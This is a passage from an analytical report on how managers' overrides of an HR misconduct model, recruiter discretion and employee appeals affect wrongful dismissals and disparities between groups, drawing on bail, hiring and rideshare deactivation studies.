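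A more appealing idea is to give wider authority to managers whose past overrides have been right. The bail study offers some support, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performs, even with hundreds of cases per judge.

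A typical manager would have far fewer overrides on record. If she cleared ten flagged employees at random in the example, there would be almost a one-in-five chance that at least seven were honest, which would look like good judgement. A firm could instead pool its records by the reason for the override. If 40 managers have cleared people because they were at a client's site, the firm may learn fairly quickly whether employees cleared for that reason usually turn out to be honest. There seems to be no trial of either approach in HR.

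Asking for a manager's own view before she sees the score would not limit her authority, and it would show whether she already had a reason to doubt the flag or thought of one afterwards. Agudo and colleagues tested this with faulty advice, but no study appears to have tested it with managers overruling an accurate HR model. Recording a view first might do harm if it makes people more attached to a bad hunch.

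In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The researchers also calculated that even if a computer combined people's estimates with the AI's as well as possible, decisions would be barely more accurate than under a simpler policy in which the AI handles the cases it is sure about and people handle the rest.

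That simpler policy has the best experimental support of these designs, though not in HR. Agarwal and colleagues first measured how often people were right when they saw each level of AI confidence. If the AI's estimates are reliable and it gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, accepting its answer will be right 95% of the time. People who saw such confident estimates were right less often than that, so involving them reduced accuracy. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw its estimates were right more often than the AI alone would have been.

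The researchers used these measurements to predict the results of five arrangements, then tested all five. The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The best arrangement was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made no detectable difference.

The value of keeping people involved depends on how good the AI is. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial share of cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. But the fact-checkers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the statements, so the result is weak evidence about a supervisor who knows where her employee was on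 the day in question.

Fact-checking also counts both mistakes as equally bad. An employer would have to be much surer before letting a flag lead to dismissal without review, because the chance of guilt would have to exceed *w*/(*w* + *m*). In the time-record example, the model makes confident predictions only about the people it does not flag, while each flag has about an even chance of being right. A person reviewing the uncertain cases would therefore have to review all 185 flags, with enough time to find out what the time clock did not record.

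## How overrides change outcomes between groups

A supervisor can more easily find out what the time clock missed for some employees than for others. She may share an office with one group and rarely meet another that works nights. If she overturns more of the model's wrong flags in the group she knows, the firm can dismiss the two groups at different rates even though the model treats them alike.

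### Equal flags, unequal dismissals

Suppose the 1,900 honest employees in the time-record example belong to two groups. The model wrongly flags 5% of each group, but managers overturn 80% of the wrong flags in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest employees | 1,200 | 700 |
| Wrong flags | 60 (5%) | 35 (5%) |
| Wrong flags overturned | 48 | 14 |
| Wrongful dismissals | 12 (1%) | 21 (3%) |

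An honest employee in group B is three times as likely to lose her job as one in group A. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this disparity because the model's error rates are equal for both groups.

If the model wrongly flags a share *f* of honest employees in each group, and managers overturn a share *v* of a group's wrong flags, that group's wrongful dismissal rate is *f*(1 − *v*). If managers overturn 80% of wrong flags in group A but 40% in group B, the rates are 0.2*f* and 0.6*f*, so honest employees in group B face three times the risk. A model with half as many wrong flags would halve wrongful dismissals in both groups, but the risk would still be three times as high in group B.

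The overrides help both groups, though. Without them, the firm would wrongly dismiss 60 people in group A and 35 in group B. Abolishing overrides would close the gap, but it would add 62 wrongful dismissals, including 14 in group B, so group B would have little reason to want this. It would be much better to find out why managers miss so many of group B's wrong flags. If managers overturned 80% of them, as they do in group A, only seven honest employees in group B, or 1%, would lose their jobs.

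The reason may be prejudice, or managers may know less about group B's work, but the numbers in the table are the same either way.

### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an online experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct an AI that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

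The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. These people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

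Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. HR professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task and bankers chose whom to lend money to, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

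Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Even this weak influence changed the outcome for each group. Participants without AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. So the professionals, unlike many people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment with biased recommendations, did not defer blindly to the AI, but they still did not prevent the discrimination.

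Participants had also stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Overall, 60% preferred Germans, although Italian participants tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as with none. This offers some reassurance that prejudiced managers would not use a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, but the fair AI also did not reduce the effect of people's preferences.

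In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they saw their role as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge the company's guidelines, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. The sample is too small to show how common these attitudes are, and the experiment's stakes were only a few euros. Still, a firm should not count on managers to resist a discriminatory recommendation that they think serves the company.

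### When a recommendation protects the decision-maker

Managers also have to consider who will take the blame for a mistake. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how this might affect judges setting bail in Kentucky. The judges already had access to each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), based on a 24-point checklist. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The checklist stayed the same, and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. To depart from the recommendation, judges only had to give a court officer a short reason, such as "flight risk".

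The recommendation raised the rate of bail without money for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 15 percentage points, from 31%. It should have made no difference if judges cared only about the information in the risk level. For marginal cases, those close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the 2024 estimate is a rise of 7.6 percentage points from 16%, an increase of almost half. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Albright puts this increase at 30–40%.

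Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, if the judge doesn't require money. Let *b* be the blame the judge would then face. Let *d* be the chance that requiring money keeps the defendant in jail, and *c* the cost of that to the judge. The judge requires money if

*pb* > *dc*.

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.5 and *c* is 3. If *b* is 10, then *pb* is 2 and *dc* is 1.5, so the judge requires money. If the judge can cite a recommendation from the legislature, *b* might fall to 6. Then *pb* is 1.2, which is less than *dc*, so the judge releases the same defendant without requiring money, even though the prediction hasn't changed.

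The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the study doesn't measure blame. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which suggests that some judges try to pass on responsibility. But the Kentucky judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or to avoid having to give a reason. Some may also have ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had consulted the levels in about 81% of cases, and adjusting for this reduces the effect on marginal cases from 7.6 points to 6.2.

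### The same recommendation, a wider racial gap

The 2024 version of the study also found that, as in the two-group example, the recommendation helped both groups but helped white defendants much more than Black defendants. Before the law, judges set bail without money at similar rates for both groups. The recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and a gap appeared between the groups even among people with identical risk scores.

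The actual gap across all defendants was 9.3 points. If judges had always followed the recommendation, 3.3 points would have remained because fewer Black defendants had low or moderate scores. Judges' discretion accounted for the other 6 points.

Most of the difference arose because some judges responded to the recommendation more than others. Much less came from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, perhaps because they expected it to give them less political cover. But this link is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes whether a county is rural, so something else about urban courts might explain the weaker response.

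A firm could have the same problem even if every manager treated both groups alike. Suppose head office managers overturn 90% of wrong flags and warehouse managers overturn 30%, regardless of group. If 50 of group A's 60 wrong flags are at head office, but only 6 of group B's 35 are, managers will overturn 48 in group A and about 14 in group B, as in the table above. Investigators who looked for prejudice in each manager's decisions would find none, but honest employees in group B would still be three times as likely to lose their jobs as those in group A.

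### What could hold for managers

The Kentucky recommendation protected lenient judges from blame. Managers probably worry about blame too, but in a misconduct case this would usually work against the employee, because a flag for falsified time records protects a manager who dismisses someone.

Blame can change a manager's decisions a great deal. If the firm thinks a wrongful dismissal is four times as bad as a missed falsifier, then by the break-even rule it should want her to clear anyone whose flag has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. But if her boss would blame her four times as much for a missed falsifier as for a wrongful dismissal, she should protect herself by clearing an employee only when that chance exceeds 80%. If warehouse managers fear blame more than head-office managers do, and more of group B works in the warehouse, the firm's system of blame could produce the gap between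 groups.

Other parts of the Kentucky case are less likely to apply to companies. Kentucky's judges are elected and have reason to worry about public anger, while most managers worry about their superiors. A software vendor's recommendation also lacks the authority of a state law, although it may have nearly as much influence in a firm whose chief executive chose the software. The explanation about political cover in racially mixed counties has no obvious equivalent in a company. It seems much safer to apply the more general lesson that people respond differently to the same recommendation and that this can affect groups unequally.

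### Recruiters who brought the list closer to parity

Recruiters' discretion narrowed a gender gap at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from the company's CV database. Recruiters could look at these recommendations before doing their own search, or skip them. Either way, they decided whom to contact. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

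Kaya and Bogers measured how likely a woman in the database was to be on a list compared with a man. A ratio of 1 means both were equally likely, and a lower ratio means women were less likely.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the AI | 0.813 |
| Contacted when the recruiter looked at the AI's list | 0.854 |
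| – chosen from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – found in the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.876 |

The AI's recommendations were furthest from parity, and recruiters who combined them with their own search came closest. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight can reduce bias, and that recruiters and the AI together do better than either alone.

The first conclusion is more secure than the second because it rests on a comparison of recruiters' choices with the AI's for the same vacancies. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters evidently chose a more balanced group than the AI would have contacted by itself.

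The comparison between using and skipping the AI is weaker because recruiters chose when to skip it, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's own ratio was 0.710 for vacancies where they used it and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The two sets of vacancies therefore probably differed by about 0.03 before the recruiters did anything, which is most of the 0.041 difference between 0.854 and 0.813. The paper calls this difference statistically significant but reports it as 0.063, which doesn't match its own scores.

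A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove that the AI made more mistakes about women. The ratio compares recommendations with everyone in the database, including people unsuited to the vacancy, so an accurate AI filling mostly electricians' jobs would recommend more men. But when Kaya and Bogers compared only candidates in the same job category, men were more likely to be contacted in 85% of categories, so the job mix is unlikely to explain the whole difference. They suspect that the AI learned a bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos.

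It is also unclear how recruiters who could not see gender improved the balance. They may have done so partly by taking more care. When they skipped the AI, the ratio was 0.687 for candidates they saw in search results, 0.693 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 for those they contacted. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance, so Jobindex does not seem to have had the problem found among Kentucky's judges. All its recruiters used the same search system, which may have kept their choices similar.

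The study covers contact with candidates but not hiring, because Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. Contacting a more balanced group did not reduce the share of candidates who responded positively, but employers could still undo the improvement in balance later.

### How an equal shortlist can lead to unequal hires

Some firms try to improve gender balance before managers make their choices by requiring the model to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that this may achieve little even if hiring managers are unbiased. The effect depends on how closely the managers' judgements match the model's.

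Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and their scores have the same distribution. The model shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. The shortlisted women have lower scores on average, because they are the top third of the women, while the shortlisted men are the top seventh of the men. If the manager judges applicants exactly as the model does, she will hire the ten highest scorers of the original 100, about seven men and three women, just as she would have without the shortlist. If her judgements are unrelated to the model's, the women on the shortlist are as likely to impress her as the men, and she will hire about five of each.

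Real managers are somewhere in between. Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of almost 800,000 applicants to eight US technology firms to estimate how closely screening decisions matched managers' later judgements. The average correlation was 0.43. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where most applicants were men.

| | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among hires (estimated) |
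|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The equal shortlist would close about half of the gap to parity. This is an estimate, because the firms did not test the policy in an experiment, and it assumes that managers treat men and women alike and don't react to the new shortlist. A manager who believed that the women were shortlisted only to meet a target might become biased against them.

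In the simulation, women made up 50% of the shortlist but only 41% of hires, even though the managers were not biased. Biased managers could produce the same drop, so the percentages alone cannot show whether bias caused it.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, chosen so that the manager is likely to rate the men and women similarly. In further simulations, this produced the most balanced hires of the seven methods they compared, usually with little loss of quality. They had no data on job performance, so they simulated quality too. Their theory also implies that a firm will hire better people when the model and the manager agree less, provided each remains as accurate as before, because a manager who only repeats the model's judgement adds no information.

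### Is discretion a source of bias or a corrective?

The argument that discretion causes bias is strongest when the model already treats groups alike. If wrong flags are equally common in both groups, the gap in wrongful dismissals starts at zero, and managers can only keep it there or widen it. The racial gap in Kentucky opened because judges followed the same recommendation to different degrees. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices even when the AI was fair.

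The case for using human judgment to correct a model is strongest when the model is biased. Jobindex's AI was less likely to recommend women than men overall, so recruiters had a gap to narrow. Jobindex's experience is therefore weak evidence that recruiters would improve the balance of a model that was already fair. People may not improve on a biased model either, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment did not correct a biased AI even after a warning.

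Managers' overrides of an accurate model therefore seem likely to widen the gap between groups somewhat, unless the firm takes steps to prevent it. That counts against overrides only if they don't prevent enough wrongful dismissals to make up for it. In the two-group example, they prevent 62 and make every honest employee safer. However, most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made worse decisions than the algorithm they overrode, while the child protection teams probably improved on the score they were given. An employer needs to know how many errors its managers correct as well as how they distribute the corrections between groups.

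### What a firm would have to measure

To compare how well managers correct the model's mistakes in each group, the firm would need to check a random sample of overturned and confirmed flags from each group. It could then calculate *v*, the share of wrong flags that managers overturned. Override rates alone are not enough, because managers might overturn 60% of all flags in one group and 30% in another if the model's flags were wrong twice as often in the first.

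An employer should measure how often managers overturn correct flags in each group, as well as wrong ones. If managers overturn 80% of group A's wrong flags but only 10% of its correct ones, they are probably well informed about group A. If they overturn 80% of both, they are lenient towards group A, and giving them more information about group B may not close the gap between the groups.

The firm also needs to compare groups under the same manager. If the gap disappears in that comparison, as most of it did in Kentucky, the problem is that some managers overturn far fewer wrong flags than others. Giving the warehouse managers more time or protection from blame might then help more than bias training. If the gap remains, the firm should check whether the manager treats the two groups differently or knows more about one than the other.

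The firm can tell whether the recommendation is widening or narrowing the gap only if it knows what managers would have decided without it. It could record managers' views before showing them the recommendation, or withhold the recommendation in a random set of low-stakes cases. The Joint Research Centre could tell that the generic AI had biased people against women only because it had a comparison group without AI.

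For hiring, the firm should check how closely the model's scores match managers' independent ratings, and then how well the people it hired perform. If the women managers hire perform clearly better than the men, managers may be holding women to a higher standard, although this comparison is only suggestive without results for rejected applicants.

Small numbers of cases will limit what most firms can learn. In the two-group example, the difference between 48 of 60 and 14 of 35 is too large to plausibly be chance. But if managers had overturned 23 of group B's 35 wrong flags, the gap would be 14 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Few employers have 2,000 staff and fully investigate every flag, so firms might have to combine several years of cases.

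They also need to know which group each person belongs to. Jobindex stopped asking candidates for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not use it, and Kaya and Bogers later had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. An employer can avoid this by keeping the information in a separate file that its auditors can open but its managers cannot.

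## What employee feedback can correct

An employee who learns that the model has flagged her time records as falsified knows at once whether she falsified them. Her manager does not, and an audit to find out might take weeks. If the flag is wrong, she may also know why.

An employee can supply facts before the firm decides, appeal afterwards, or join colleagues in objecting to the system through a union or a works council (an elected body that represents employees in many European firms). The firm gets different information through each of these channels, and different errors go unnoticed in each.

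### What each channel adds

The employee who corrected his time sheet the next morning could forward the message he sent with the correction. Neither the model nor his supervisor has that message, and if the firm reads it before deciding, he doesn't lose a day's pay. But he has to know which entry looks suspicious, and he can supply only the evidence he has. If the time clock lost a whole morning of readings, he can say he was at his desk but may be unable to prove it.

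An appeal lets a dismissed employee respond to the firm's reasons as well as to the model's flag. For example, his supervisor may have read the message and thought it concerned a different week, which he could not have known until she decided. An appeal can also put the case before someone new. But it comes too late to prevent the dismissal, so even if he wins, he has gone weeks without pay and his colleagues may have heard that he cheated.

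Individual replies and appeals work badly when the rule itself is at fault. Suppose the model treats time sheets completed after midnight as suspicious, and night workers usually complete theirs at the end of a shift. The firm might clear these workers one at a time without noticing that the model will flag others for the same reason next month. A union that represents 30 of them can see what their cases have in common. It can also object to the system's design, such as where the cut-off is set or whether people are dismissed by default. The Meta plaintiffs made this kind of objection when they claimed that people on leave could not build up scores.

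But a union usually can't tell whether a particular member falsified her records, and it may not take up a complaint that only two members share.

### Errors that nobody reports

The model in the time-record example misses 10 employees who falsified records, and none of them will report the error, since people have a reason to report only the errors that hurt them. This limitation is tolerable for a misconduct model because wrongful dismissals are more harmful than missed cases.

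In hiring, the more harmful error is rejecting a qualified applicant, and she usually cannot recognise it. While a wrongly dismissed employee can check the accusation against her own memory, a rejected applicant would have to compare her application with those of the shortlisted candidates, which she has never seen. She knows only that she was unsuccessful, as were hundreds of others, most of them perhaps rightly. An employee whom the firm leaves off a promotion list because a model predicts that he will resign has the same difficulty, and he may not even know there was a list.

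An employer could show applicants the facts its software extracted from their CVs, so that someone whose degree it missed could correct the entry. This would not help an applicant whom the model underrated even with the correct facts about her. Recruiters would have to read a random sample of rejected applications to find her. A union is also unlikely to help her much, since it mainly represents people who already have jobs.

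### What an appeal needs

A dismissed employee first needs to know that a model was involved. If her dismissal letter mentions only "a review of your time records", she may use her appeal to argue that her supervisor dislikes her, when the cause was a missing clock reading. Workers do not always suspect a model. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, many workers said that people ultimately made the decisions that reached them through the app. Some answers about who decided on orders and pay included "a team in Bangalore".

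She also needs the data and the reasons. If the firm tells her that her time sheet shows eight hours on 4 March and the clock shows none, she can ask the client for its visitors' log. She cannot answer a bare statement that she is "48.6% likely to have falsified time records". Employees can check a date without maths, though one of the Indian workers may be right that drivers would not understand the model's maths even if companies explained it. A firm may have to withhold some details when a complaint comes from a customer or a colleague who could face reprisals, but time records rarely raise that difficulty.

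The supervisor who made the first decision should not hear the appeal, because upholding it would mean admitting her own mistake. The new reviewer must also be able to look at new evidence. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not pick out a model's worst errors from the facts the model had already used, and a second supervisor with the same time records would probably do no better. The reviewer must also be able to reverse the decision, because if he can only advise the first supervisor to reconsider, she still decides the outcome.

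Ride and delivery platforms "deactivate" drivers by blocking their access to the app, which stops them working. Some of these decisions get a stronger review than others. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Washington State law under which a panel hears appeals that the two sides cannot settle informally. The panel includes a neutral member whom both sides accept, and it can make binding decisions and award back pay. At Lyft, according to *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025), the evidence is reviewed by another member of the company's own safety team, who did not make the first decision but is not independent of the company.

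An appeal must also finish while the job still matters to the employee. If she has rent to pay, she may take other work after a month, and an order to reinstate her in the fifth month is then worth little. The firm therefore needs a short deadline for answering appeals. A short deadline for filing them can hurt the employee, since three days may not be long enough to get a log from a client. Back pay shifts some of the cost of delay to the firm. Washington bases it on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the deactivation.

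Finally, the employee has to believe that appealing will not make things worse. If she wins, she goes back to the supervisor who dismissed her, who may still control her shifts and her next appraisal. The Stand's *Union-supporting Uber driver reinstated following outcry* (2016) reports that Uber deactivated Kuel, a Seattle driver and leading advocate of unionisation, without notice. He went to its offices three times and could not get a clear explanation. Uber reinstated him after fellow drivers, union staff and a city councillor's representative went with him. Another driver with a complaint might well have kept quiet for fear of retaliation, although none of this proves that Uber was retaliating.

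### How much depends on who appeals

Suppose the firm in the time-record example dismisses all 185 people the model flags, including 95 honest employees, and then offers an appeal. If 60% of the 95 appeal and 70% of those succeed, the firm reinstates about 40 and leaves 55 dismissed. In the table, the success rate stays at 70% and only the number who appeal changes.

| Share of the 95 who appeal | Appeals | Reinstated | Still wrongly dismissed |
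|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 13 | 82 |
| 40% | 38 | 27 | 68 |
| 60% | 57 | 40 | 55 |
| 80% | 76 | 53 | 42 |

Equally accurate reviews can therefore correct a seventh of the wrongful dismissals or more than half of them, depending on how many people appeal. The quality of the review matters just as much. If 60% appeal but the reviewer checks only the original time records and upholds 10% of their appeals, about six people get their jobs back.

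The firm can't tell from the success rate of appeals what share of honest employees it reinstates. Suppose 30% of the 90 falsifiers also appeal and a tenth of those appeals succeed, which is about three people. With the 57 appeals from honest employees, 40 of which succeed, the firm hears 84 appeals and upholds 43, or 51%. If honest employees and falsifiers were all a third as likely to appeal, the firm would hear 28 appeals and uphold about 14. Its success rate would be the same, but it would reinstate only 13 honest employees instead of 40.

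Employees who don't appeal are unlikely to be a random sample. An employee whose visa depends on her employer's goodwill, or who needs a reference next week, has more to lose by appealing. Suppose the 95 wrongly dismissed employees include 60 from group A and 35 from group B, as before, and 70% of those in group A appeal but only 43% of those in group B. There are still 57 appeals and about 40 reinstatements, but about half of the wrongly dismissed employees in group A stay dismissed, compared with 70% in group B, even though the model and the reviewers treated both groups alike.

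Asking everyone for their side before deciding reduces this problem, because replying to a question takes less nerve than challenging a dismissal. If 90% of the 95 honest employees replied and 70% of the replies convinced the firm, about 60 would keep their jobs. The other 35 would still lose theirs, more than the 19 whom well-informed managers wrongly dismissed in the earlier example. But managers and employees know different things, so a manager who reads the replies could probably make fewer wrongful dismissals than in either case.

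More appeals also mean more work for reviewers. If each of the 84 took half a day, one person would need about two months to review them. Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, is changing its procedures because of a surge in claims. Justice Hatcher has warned that its capacity to hear major cases is suffering, according to Dynamic Business.

### What happened when drivers appealed

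Most of the available figures on appeals come from platforms, and they seem to contradict each other. We also don't know how accurate the original decisions were. Platforms deactivate drivers over customer complaints, background checks and suspected fraud, so a high rate of successful appeals might reflect less accurate predictions than this report assumes.

In 2021, Seattle gave drivers the first right in the United States to challenge a deactivation through arbitration. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated the scheme. According to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, about 80% of the drivers whom the Drivers Union helped through the city's resolution centre got back on the app. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite the same study for the broader claim that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on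 appeal. The narrower claim is safer, because drivers who sought the union's help may have had stronger cases, and that help may have strengthened them further. Some drivers may also have been reinstated after supplying a missing document, which would not mean that the original decision was a mistake.

Drivers who got back on the app had been suspended for a median of 111 days. If the 40 reinstated employees in the example each waited that long, they would together lose about 12 years of work. Seattle's rules set a fallback rate of $200 a day for when the platform would not provide or accept earnings records. At that rate, a 111-day suspension comes to $22,200 before interest.

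In New York, two organisations reported nearly opposite results for drivers seeking reinstatement. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund analysed nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from deactivated drivers. At least 70% said they had received no prior notice, which would have left them no chance to supply facts beforehand. Of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% remained locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, told Khafagy that it had got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in the previous year, 90% of the cases it opened.

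Both could be roughly accurate. Drivers who are back at work have less reason to fill in a survey about deactivation, so the survey probably missed many successful appeals. The guild counts only cases it opened, which may leave out the drivers with the least chance of success and include short suspensions that were easy to lift. Lyft said the survey was unrepresentative. Uber said it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety reasons. Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* puts that number at about 1,500 people.

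Chicago's figure is even lower. NBC Chicago reports that 20,659 drivers there lost their licences after Uber or Lyft deactivated them, and that only 3.7% of deactivated drivers regained their licences over five years. The 3.7% is out of all deactivated drivers, including those who never appealed. In the time-record example, the firm that upheld 51% of appeals reinstated 23% of everyone it had dismissed when many people appealed, and 8% when few did. Chicago's figure could mean that most deactivations were justified, that few drivers appealed, or that appeals were ineffective. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) notes that the city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones.

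Some workers cannot appeal at all. Washington's agreement with Uber excludes deactivations for physical or sexual assault, harassment and discrimination, which are the accusations an innocent driver would most want to answer (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*). In Australia, the tribunal could not consider one driver's case because he had worked for Uber for less than six months (Fair Work Mate, *Application by the Applicant*, 2026). In California, a drivers' group has sued Uber for allegedly failing to provide the appeals process that state law requires (Wallace, *USA*, 2026).

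Outside review does not always favour the worker. Fair Work Mate also summarises the case of an Uber Eats courier who received a preliminary notice a week before his deactivation. The Australian tribunal found that Uber had treated him fairly. In another case on the site, the tribunal found that Uber had unfairly deactivated a driver in June 2025, but he had to wait until 2026 for the decision.

### What workers can do together

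The Seattle results suggest that help from a union matters, though drivers were not randomly assigned to receive it. The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* argues that rights have little effect unless someone helps drivers use them. The union has an interest in making this claim, but independent research is consistent with it. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of decisions by public bodies, found that people wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible.

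A union can also collect evidence that no single worker has. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues spent six months building a tool with Washington's largest rideshare union to calculate what deactivated drivers had lost. Staff had been copying earnings from screenshots into spreadsheets. The tool cut the time to write each case report from two or three hours to about two minutes. It also gave the union's lawyers drivers' trip records, so they could check what the platform told them. During a three-month trial, 178 accounts signed up, although security warnings from the platforms frightened some drivers. The trial did not test whether drivers won more appeals.

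There is less evidence that workers can change the system itself. Washington's drivers helped negotiate their appeals process, so collective pressure can at least change how a platform handles its errors. During the fieldwork for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, quick-commerce workers in Delhi went on strike by switching off their IDs and refusing orders, and one worker complained that the company never consulted them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, cites earlier research suggesting that algorithmic management makes such resistance harder, because impersonal commands replace a supervisor workers could confront. Office employees who share a building and have a works council may find it easier to organise, but they also need access to the data, because a works council that sees only the vendor's accuracy figure would not learn that more than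 half of the flags are wrong.

### Whether people find the decision fair

An appeal can correct a mistake and make people feel better about the process, but either effect can occur without the other. Studies of perceived fairness therefore measure something different from studies of reinstatement.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on how people judge personnel decisions made by algorithms and by humans. Three compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

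| Participants | Decision | Fairness if humans decide | Fairness if an algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online workers | Layoffs or promotions | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 |

The online workers thought an algorithm would use more factors than managers would, but would take less account of qualities such as leadership and attitude. Newman and colleagues argue that people think algorithms reduce them to numbers and ignore context.

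The experiment with university employees is the most realistic, because they knew that their HR practices were about to change. It also produced the smallest difference, 0.17 points. Emphasising personal qualities instead of figures such as hours worked made a slightly larger difference, 0.28 points, regardless of who decided. The university never introduced the policy, so these employees were judging only a proposal.

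In the performance-review experiment, employees could record a video before the decision to put their figures in context. Participants still thought the process was less fair when an algorithm assessed the video. All participants read about the same video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chance to explain helped.

A fourth experiment varied how much authority managers had over bonuses. Participants thought the process about as unfair when an HR team could adjust an algorithm's bonuses by up to 10% as when the algorithm decided alone. They thought it much fairer when the team made the decision and could choose whether to consult the algorithm. A firm is therefore unlikely to win employees' trust by letting managers make only small changes to an algorithm's decisions.

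Explaining the criteria did not always help either. In the fifth experiment, students preparing for a video interview thought the process was fairer when they knew what a human evaluator would look for, but knowing what an algorithm would look for made no detectable difference. Harmon suggests in Michigan Ross' *Algorithm & Blues* that these attitudes could slowly change if firms show that decisions made by machines are fairer.

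None of these experiments included an appeal. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested one with 267 people who read about a fictional algorithm for approving loans. Some descriptions included explanations, human oversight or a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. There was no evidence that human oversight improved either rating, and further analysis suggested that oversight might make the process seem less consistent and more open to bias.

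Participants did not necessarily feel that an appeal gave them a voice or any influence over the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which none of several appeal designs improved perceptions of fairness. A right to appeal probably makes a decision procedure look somewhat fairer, but a loan applicant reading a description has much less at stake than an employee who has lost her job.

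### Do appeals merely make a bad process feel fair?

The loan experiment partly supports the objection that appeals are cosmetic. Participants rated the procedure as fairer after reading about a right to contest that none of them had used. A firm might seem fairer to its employees even if nobody read their appeals, so satisfied employees are poor evidence that the firm corrects its mistakes.

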